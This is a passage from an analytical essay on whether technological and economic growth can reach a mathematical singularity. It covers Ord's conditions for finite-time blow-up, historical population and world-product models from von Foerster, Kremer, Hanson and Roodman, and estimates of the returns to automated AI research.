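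Moravec had tried a simpler model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed follows Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, the curve of computer speed has a singularity. If both contribute, computer speed follows Moore's law for a long time, until the computers' contribution becomes dominant and the curve rises to infinity.

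He considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. So he weakened the assumption, making the speed of each computer only proportional to knowledge, but he also made the number of computers proportional to knowledge. Total computing power then rises as the square of knowledge, which still produces a singularity, whereas either effect alone would give only exponential growth.

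In a mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson quoted an objection from the programmer Hal Finney. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing at a rate proportional to computing power, because returns would diminish and it would become harder to coordinate so many computers and people. Whether this prevents a singularity depends on how computing power increases with knowledge. Suppose the rate rises only with the square root of computing power. If computing power is the square of knowledge, growth is exponential. If every piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as in Moravec's first version, there is still a singularity.

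### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a power law, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. He writes the general equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any formula for how progress depends on the current level. The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those steps:

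t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f to stay above zero as A grows, since otherwise progress would stop at some level.

The formula f(A) = A log A lies between the two kinds of growth. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to log A. The nth doubling therefore takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any number. The integral diverges, so A does not become infinite in finite time. Growth is doubly exponential, which means the exponent grows exponentially.

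Moravec used a slight variant, A(1 + log A), which allows A to start at 1. With k again at 0.1, A reaches 5.6 after 10 years, about 600 after 20, roughly 190 million after 30 and a 24-digit number after 40, but it never becomes infinite. If the term in brackets is squared, A reaches a singularity at year 10.

Kurzweil chose the same formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He derived doubly exponential growth in two ways. In the first, knowledge grows in proportion to both the power of computers and the resources people devote to computing. He assumed those resources were growing exponentially anyway, and their growth causes the acceleration. The second uses a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, which would produce a singularity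 in Kurzweil's equation. Kurzweil thought this was an overstatement, since doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to him. He instead made the value to each user rise with the logarithm of the network's size.

He also had data showing that the doubling time of computing power fell from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2005. He doubted that knowledge could become infinite in a finite world. But finite resources would also end doubly exponential and ordinary exponential growth, so they don't help us decide which equation fits best before the limits matter.

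Ord also describes a plausible way for A log A to arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows as the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another's work, total progress is proportional to A log A. But the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a little duplicated work or a slight rise in difficulty would be enough to move growth outside it. Ord says the possibility would be little more than a footnote if improvement were continuous.

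### Improvement comes in rounds

All the equations so far assume that every gain feeds back at once. In practice, someone has to design and train a new AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. Each step adds f(A) to the current level and takes a length of time he calls the generation time.

Suppose that the generation time is always one year and that f(A) = A². In the smooth version, dA/dt = A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after a year. With yearly steps, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. By any given date the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each pass has added a finite amount, so A is still finite. This holds for any formula for the gains, and also when the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum.

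In that example, the doubling time falls from twelve months in the first pass to about one month in the fifth, although the generation time never changes. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, but it does not show that the growth will end in a singularity.

Ord also covers the case where AI companies improve their methods continuously rather than in distinct generations. He uses an equation in which growth today depends on the value of A a fixed time ago. Suppose the delay is three months. Growth over the next three months then depends only on values A has already had, which are finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period. The same reasoning applies to every later three-month period. A singularity is therefore impossible unless the delay shrinks towards zero, even if overlapping improvements make the curve smooth.

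The time per pass also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, the passes take 1, 1/2, 1/3 ... of a year, and the total grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 ... of a year, and the total stays below 20 months. The requirement on the gains is much weaker. They can even shrink as 1/n, so long as their total has no upper limit. Growth is singular when both conditions hold, and greatly exceeding one does not make up for failing the other.

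Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, shortly after the second year, to a number with 620 digits, but the process has no singularity. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity after about a hundred years, but after 50 years A has reached only about 70. Whether growth ends in a singularity can therefore have very little to do with how fast it is during any period people care about.

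The singularity in Solomonoff's model also depends on shrinking generation times. Ord reduces the model to a series that Chalmers also uses, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, so that infinitely many doublings occur before year 4. The table compares this series with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change its production.

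| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | year 3 | year 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | year 3.875 | year 4 |
| 10th | 1,024 | a day and a half before year 4 | year 5.25 |
| 20th | about a million | two minutes before year 4 | year 7.75 |

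The two versions are identical until three months before the singular date. In those last three months, the version without a minimum doubles infinitely many times, while the version with one doubles once. By year 4, the version with the minimum has doubled five times, a factor of 32, and from then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. Shortening the minimum to one day would add only six more doublings by year 4, for a total factor of about 2,000, although speed would then double daily.

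Ord thinks that some such minimum is very likely. The time lags differ greatly between parts of the process. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say the software loop has the shortest lags, since it requires only training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest, since it requires new factories. Ord's examples range from decades for replacing today's most advanced method of printing circuits on chips, to months for a better way to train a model, to seconds for rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model. The shortest loops are also the most limited. A fixed model that keeps rewriting its surrounding software will probably find some improvements and then run out of them.

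Super-exponential growth without a singularity is therefore the normal outcome in Ord's model. Such growth can still be worryingly fast, since a million-fold gain in the table takes less than eight years instead of four. Ord also says that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would bring many of the same dangers.

### Infinite on one scale and finite on another

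The shape of a growth curve also depends on how people measure A. For example, a chess program whose Elo rating rises steadily is gaining strength exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

A singularity survives this kind of change, because if a quantity exceeds every bound before some date, so does its logarithm. The logarithm may grow much more slowly until then. In Moravec's first model, with computers doing all the research, computing speed follows the p = 2 curve and knowledge is its logarithm. With k at 0.1, both become infinite at year 10. One second before that, speed has reached more than 300 million times its starting value, while knowledge, which started at 0, is still just under 20. Taking the logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, so super-exponential growth is less robust than a singularity.

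Some measures, however, have an upper limit, and for these the agreement no longer holds. For example, a system that completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a year fails once in every 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five years, once in 100 after nine years, and not at all after ten. The average number of tasks between failures is exactly the p = 2 curve from the first table, multiplied by ten, and it becomes infinite at year 10. This infinity means only that the system's reliability has reached 100%, which few real systems achieve but which is not paradoxical.

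Ord compares this with a distinction in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, published by Karl Schwarzschild in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates and disappears with a better choice, whereas the singularity at the centre does not.

A common measure of AI progress has the same weakness. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Ord argues that if this time horizon became infinite, it would show only that the system no longer fails at the kinds of task in the test, however long they are. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. An infinite horizon would also provide little evidence about generation times,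 since it measures the length of tasks a system can handle, not how quickly the system works.

Efficiency raises a similar difficulty. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but perhaps not those where nobody has a clear way to score the answers, because recent training methods have relied heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord regards models of efficiency as a rough lower bound on an intelligence explosion, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable, but it assumes that efficiency gains continue as the models predict.

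### Phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum and each pass improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through distinct phases:

- At first, human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI systems take over more of the work, each pass gets shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- When the passes can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential.
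- Eventually A approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

A model with a singularity would fit the data only in the second phase. It might fit very well there and still predict what comes next very inaccurately.

Ord warns about that kind of extrapolation. Suppose that some measure of capability, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. An economist used to the power law might still conclude from the first three months that the curve was heading for a singularity.

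The blow-up condition depends on f all the way to infinity, and observers only see part of it. Consider a process that grows at exactly 10% a year until A reaches 1,000, which takes 69 years, and then switches to p = 2 with no jump in speed. It has a singularity ten years later, although even perfect data from the first 69 years would have looked like an ordinary exponential. Conversely, a process could follow the p = 2 curve up to the same level, ten days or less before its apparent singularity, and then grow exponentially for ever.

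Such sudden switches are artificial, and it would be odd to ignore past returns without a specific reason to expect one. Ord himself counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He points out that even this evidence may be of little use when the exponent is near 1, because measurements of AI capability are rough and the predictions are extremely sensitive to small differences. He also proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times, since the prospects for singular growth depend on how far and how quickly those can fall.

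## Has human history ever been on course for a singularity?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. The formula fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, it gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

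The formula is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2, so the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In the table below, the recorded figures up to 1950 are estimates that the economist Brad DeLong lists in DeLong (1998), and the later ones are approximate United Nations figures.

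| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 680 million | 720 million |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| October 2026 | 1.7 trillion | 8.3 billion |

World population kept up with the formula for more than thirty years after 1960. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell below the curve around the turn of the century. The three authors had given their date an uncertainty of only five and a half years.

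According to Time's 1960 article *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to population growth. But he and his colleagues had a serious reason for choosing that kind of curve. Most animals compete harder for food as their numbers rise, which slows population growth. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The researchers thought people could avoid the infinity by having only slightly more than two children per family. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

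### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a more detailed mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It combines two assumptions, which Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. The first is that more people have more ideas. Everyone can use a good idea at the same time, so twice as many people should improve technology about twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology determines how many people the land can support, and whenever technology raises incomes, the population grows until the gain is gone.

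In the simplest version, technology's growth rate is proportional to the population, and the population is proportional to the level of technology. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which gives dN/dt = kN², the p = 2 case from the previous section. Both assumptions are necessary for faster-than-exponential growth. If the population stayed fixed, technology would only grow exponentially, and if technology improved at a fixed percentage rate regardless of population, the population would grow exponentially too.

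There is evidence for each assumption. Kremer found that among societies with no technological contact, those that began with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology had made their populations larger but not significantly richer. This evidence doesn't determine p very precisely. Kremer estimated it at about 2.2, using population figures up to 1960.

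The Malthusian assumption stopped holding during the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries became richer. One explanation Roodman discusses is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. More people could still produce more ideas, but higher output no longer produced proportionately more people, which was enough to end the acceleration without a shortage of food or space.

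Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. Roodman thinks the steady growth is harder to explain. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. If population growth were the source of new ideas, income growth should have slowed as well. Perhaps it didn't because a growing share of people went into research, as they did to sustain Moore's law, but that share can't keep rising forever. AI systems that do research could supply the missing link in Kremer's loop, since companies can build more of them when output rises.

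### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson offered a different reading of the same history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, studied world product, the value of everything the world produces, over two million years. He described it as a few long periods of exponential growth with a much faster mode taking over each time. These are the results from the version he revised in May 2000:

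| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The late date for industry results from how Hanson combines the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, their combined output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The transition is abrupt when a is large and slow when a is near zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which also helped farmers. In this model, the world was still in the middle of its industrial transition in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. When Hanson instead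 added the modes together, industry doubled every 15 years, but the fit needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret.

To estimate the next mode's doubling time, Hanson divided industry's doubling time by each of the three earlier speed-ups and got between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If the whole economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. In his later abstract, from December 2000, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century, with a doubling time he expected to be days.

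Three speed-ups are very few to base a forecast on, and one of them starts from brain size rather than economic output. The timing is even less certain. The next speed-up was due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on how long Hanson assumed a growth mode lasts. His industrial doubling time also looks too short. With his fitted numbers, world product should have taken about 13 years to double in the period before 2020, but it took about 19, from 2000 to 2019.

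Each of Hanson's modes is an ordinary exponential, but an infinite series of them could produce a singularity. If every mode were a hundred times faster than the last and lasted the same number of doublings, each would take a hundredth as long as the one before, so the total time would be finite. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series. He did not know how many faster modes could follow the next one, but he thought it very likely that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades after it.

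### Roodman's smooth curve

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single model of accelerating growth to economic history since 10,000 BC. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as error. Roodman's model includes random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that change the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. When he ran the model many times from its starting point, one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

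His best estimate corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from the actual economy of 2019, the median year in which the model reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes. These figures account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

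In a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes testing that possibility by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. If the model were right, the outcomes should be scattered evenly across the range of forecasts. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

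The same problem appears in the date of 2047. On a smooth curve with his exponent, the time left before infinity is 1/(0.55 × the current growth rate). To reach infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had grown by an average of about 3.7% a year over the previous 19 years.

Roodman did not take the infinity literally, because real innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth, much as Ord's minimum generation time does. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that another explosion, if it comes, will most plausibly come through AI. He also argued from theory that standard economic models produce steady growth only when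 economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. Once output can raise every input, including technology, growth normally either accelerates or dies away. That is a good reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy, but the link between wealth and population is still broken after the demographic transition.

### One curve or several jumps?

Hanson compared his modes with a simple hyperbola, the kind of curve that von Foerster's group had used. The hyperbola missed the data by an average of 10%, and the sum of four exponentials missed by 1.8%. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, and a hyperbola has at most three, so the exponentials should fit better even if they are wrong. Hanson's hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's date is 43 years later, partly because his method and starting date were different and partly because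 he had two more decades of slow growth to include.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubted that the ancient data could settle whether growth had been accelerating along a hyperbola since the beginning of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the usual source for early populations, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

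Estimates of world product are not much more reliable than estimates of population, because historians have so little evidence of ancient incomes that they mostly multiply the estimated population by an income near subsistence. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is four million people times $400. The economist Angus Maddison made the best-known alternative series, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that he relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Hanson had even less evidence for his hunting mode, with only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

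In DeLong's list, the evidence that growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. The list has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the average growth rate was higher in the second period than in the first. If the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, about a third higher, the rate was the same in both. The list also has the population growing by 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC and by only 0.04% in the next, whereas on a smooth hyperbola the growth rate would have risen. When Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth.

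Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the paper, accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But he thought that throwing out bad data should make people less certain rather than persuade them that growth came in jumps. He argued that continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. He thought people mostly believe in separate revolutions because historians have traditionally described history that way, and that these accounts rest on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

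Garfinkel replied that the periods differ in what made them grow. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they kept moving. Farmers could clear land and breed better crops, but they depended on muscle, wind and wood for energy. Industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. He also pointed out that growth rates differ enormously between modern countries for reasons that have little to do with size, and that a country's growth can surge when an obstacle disappears. He considered the two accounts about equally plausible. Christiano agreed that the change from foraging to farming could have been a real jump, because the amount of food people grow can start to increase quickly while the amount they find stays roughly the same.

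Recent work on productivity gives some support to the idea of jumps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. Those amounts jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also found strong evidence for growth by equal amounts across countries and periods. Such growth corresponds to p = 0 between the jumps in the previous section's equation, far below the exponents that Kremer and Roodman estimated. The comparison is not quite fair, because total output also grows when there are more workers and machines. But these findings make it harder to argue that modern technology has been feeding back on itself ever more strongly.

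Jumps therefore seem to describe the last few centuries better than one smooth curve, but the data for earlier millennia are too poor to choose between them. If growth follows Roodman's curve, the next acceleration should already be visible. But if growth comes in jumps, we can infer little from a period of steady growth about when the next jump will come, and we have only two or three past examples from which to learn what causes a jump.

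### Was the industrial revolution a singularity?

In a short post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) says that the singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He says this period had everything people expect of a singularity: technology that grew exponentially and unpredictably, a disorienting change in human life, the conquest of distance, the fusion of people with machines, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, by which he means markets and modern bureaucracies. DeLong took up the idea but divided the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010.

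Industrialisation best fits the accelerating-change sense of a singularity. Even Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around it. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose, followed by a dramatic increase in less than two centuries. But income growth in the leading economies then settled at a steady rate, whereas Kurzweil's version of accelerating change requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

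The industrial revolution only partly fits the idea of a prediction horizon. Hardly anyone in 1750 could have described the world of 1918, and Roodman's model, fitted to earlier data, underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913. But Vinge thought prediction would fail because minds greater than ours would be in control, and the people who built the railways were no more intelligent than their grandparents. Prediction can therefore fail without superhuman intelligence, which makes such a failure a less useful sign that superhuman intelligence has arrived.

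Industrialisation was neither a finite-time singularity nor an intelligence explosion. Population did follow a curve that would have reached infinity at a finite date, but only until late in the twentieth century. There was some feedback between machines, since steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. But people still did the inventing, and the machines did not improve their minds.

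Shalizi's case is most relevant to the hypothesis of a change of substrate and scale. Engines took over work that muscles had done, but thinking stayed in nerve cells, so the substrate of intelligence did not change. The scale arguably did, because markets and bureaucracies spread wherever they can and coordinate millions of people who never meet. Shalizi says these systems calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way that we are. By his description, then, industrialisation reorganised human intelligence on a larger scale without creating a new kind.

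## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could take over all of AI research without causing an explosion, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find. In Kremer's account of population growth, people came up with ideas that made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. When AI does the research, the loop is similar. Better methods let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for better methods. The loop speeds up only if the added researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

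### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Most recent attempts to compare the two effects start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols describe how returns to research diminish.

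λ measures how much researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, because some of them duplicate work and all of them have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call the fishing-out effect. If β were 0, a research staff of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, however far the field had already come. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage that the same staff can add to 71% of what it was. With any β above 0, a fixed staff can't keep up even exponential growth. In Jones's original account, growth continued because better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

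### When AI supplies the researchers

Ord shows what happens when AI systems do all the research. If a company devotes an amount of compute C to running them, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power law from earlier, with a growth exponent of

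p = 1 + λ − β

So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If cumulative research effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, harder ideas cut its growth rate to 71% of what it was, but twice as much AI labour raises it by 52%. Together these make growth about 7% faster, so each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If λ is 0.35 instead, twice the labour raises the growth rate by only 27%, which is too little to offset the harder ideas, so each doubling takes 111% as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling takes one year.

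| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growth exponent (p) | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 years | 1.11 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 2.55 years |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| Singularity | year 15 | never |

An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but efficiency in the second case still rises a thousandfold in less than 17 years, with no new chips and no human researchers.

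The substitution L = CA greatly simplifies the problem. It assumes that people no longer contribute and that every gain takes effect at once, although in practice each new generation takes some minimum time. It also treats efficiency in training a model as efficiency in running one. Doubling training efficiency doesn't automatically let a company run twice as many AI researchers, though the company can often use the better method to train a smaller model that does the same work with less compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same substitution and extends it to networks of industries that speed up one another's research.

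### Estimates of r

Researchers rarely know λ and β separately, but they can estimate their ratio, r. Cunningham and colleagues show that while progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) assembled the best-known evidence on research effort, from a wide range of industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while productivity per researcher fell sharply. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the research behind Moore's law comes from this paper, but it implies a high r. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimated β at about 3 with λ set to 1, which makes r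 about a third.

Ideas therefore became harder to find in both cases, but r was about fifteen times higher in one than in the other. Evidence that research productivity is falling shows that β is above 0. It doesn't show that β is above λ. (Moore's law caused no explosion despite its high r, because denser chips did not produce more people to design them.)

Software should be a closer comparison. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied several statistical methods to the history of particular kinds of program. They estimated that r was below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, with a lot of uncertainty about both. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on this kind of evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome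 diminishing returns and cause an intelligence explosion without additional hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite both works for the more pessimistic but compatible finding that β is above 0 in software too, so better methods would not sustain the acceleration without the extra AI labour.

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did the two research inputs for which they have figures, staff and computing equipment. However, they also list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Several of these cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. Keeping their assumption that research effort triples every year, the estimates imply the following values of r:

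| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The range extends from well below 1 to well above it. It would be wider with other figures for research effort, since estimates of staff growth range from two to three times a year and no company has published how its research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders also know little about how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024, so it is hard to separate recent gains in efficiency from gains due to more chips.

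Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches much the same conclusion with a more detailed model. He separates progress in capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, from progress in efficiency, which lets it get more done on the tasks it already does. He finds that an explosion with fixed compute and fixed human labour requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and that neither can replace the other. Any tasks left to people would become a bottleneck, however efficient the AI was. If AI could do everything but never became more efficient, a fixed stock of chips would always supply the same amount of labour.

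Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is "on the knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, but that figure is more a reflection of inconclusive data than a forecast. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Even if r starts above 1, efficiency must eventually stop rising. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far an explosion would go before then. They considered starting values of r between 0.4 and 3.6 and let r fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These estimates support Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's weak version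 of the hypothesis more than the runaway growth that Thorstad criticises. But they depend on a wide range of assumed inputs, many of which are Davidson and Houlden's own judgements.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its research compute on the final training of models it released, and almost all the rest on experiments and unreleased models. If a million AI researchers joined such a company without any new chips, they would have too little compute to test most of their ideas.

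Economists describe this problem in terms of substitutes and complements. If researchers and experiments are close substitutes, a company can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they are strong complements, extra researchers soon add almost nothing unless compute grows too.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that research effort rises with the cube root of labour when compute stays fixed. This would fit a company that spends a third of its research budget on people, about the share that salaries made up in one estimate of the cost of training models. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort by only 26%, and r, measured over all inputs together, must exceed 3 instead of 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Every estimate in the table is well below 3.

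But better methods can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double and the threshold falls back to 1. Much of the disagreement about compute is therefore about how large the experiments need to be. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from small models, each gain in efficiency lets it run more experiments. That may not happen if it has to test every idea at nearly the size of its largest model, because those models keep growing.

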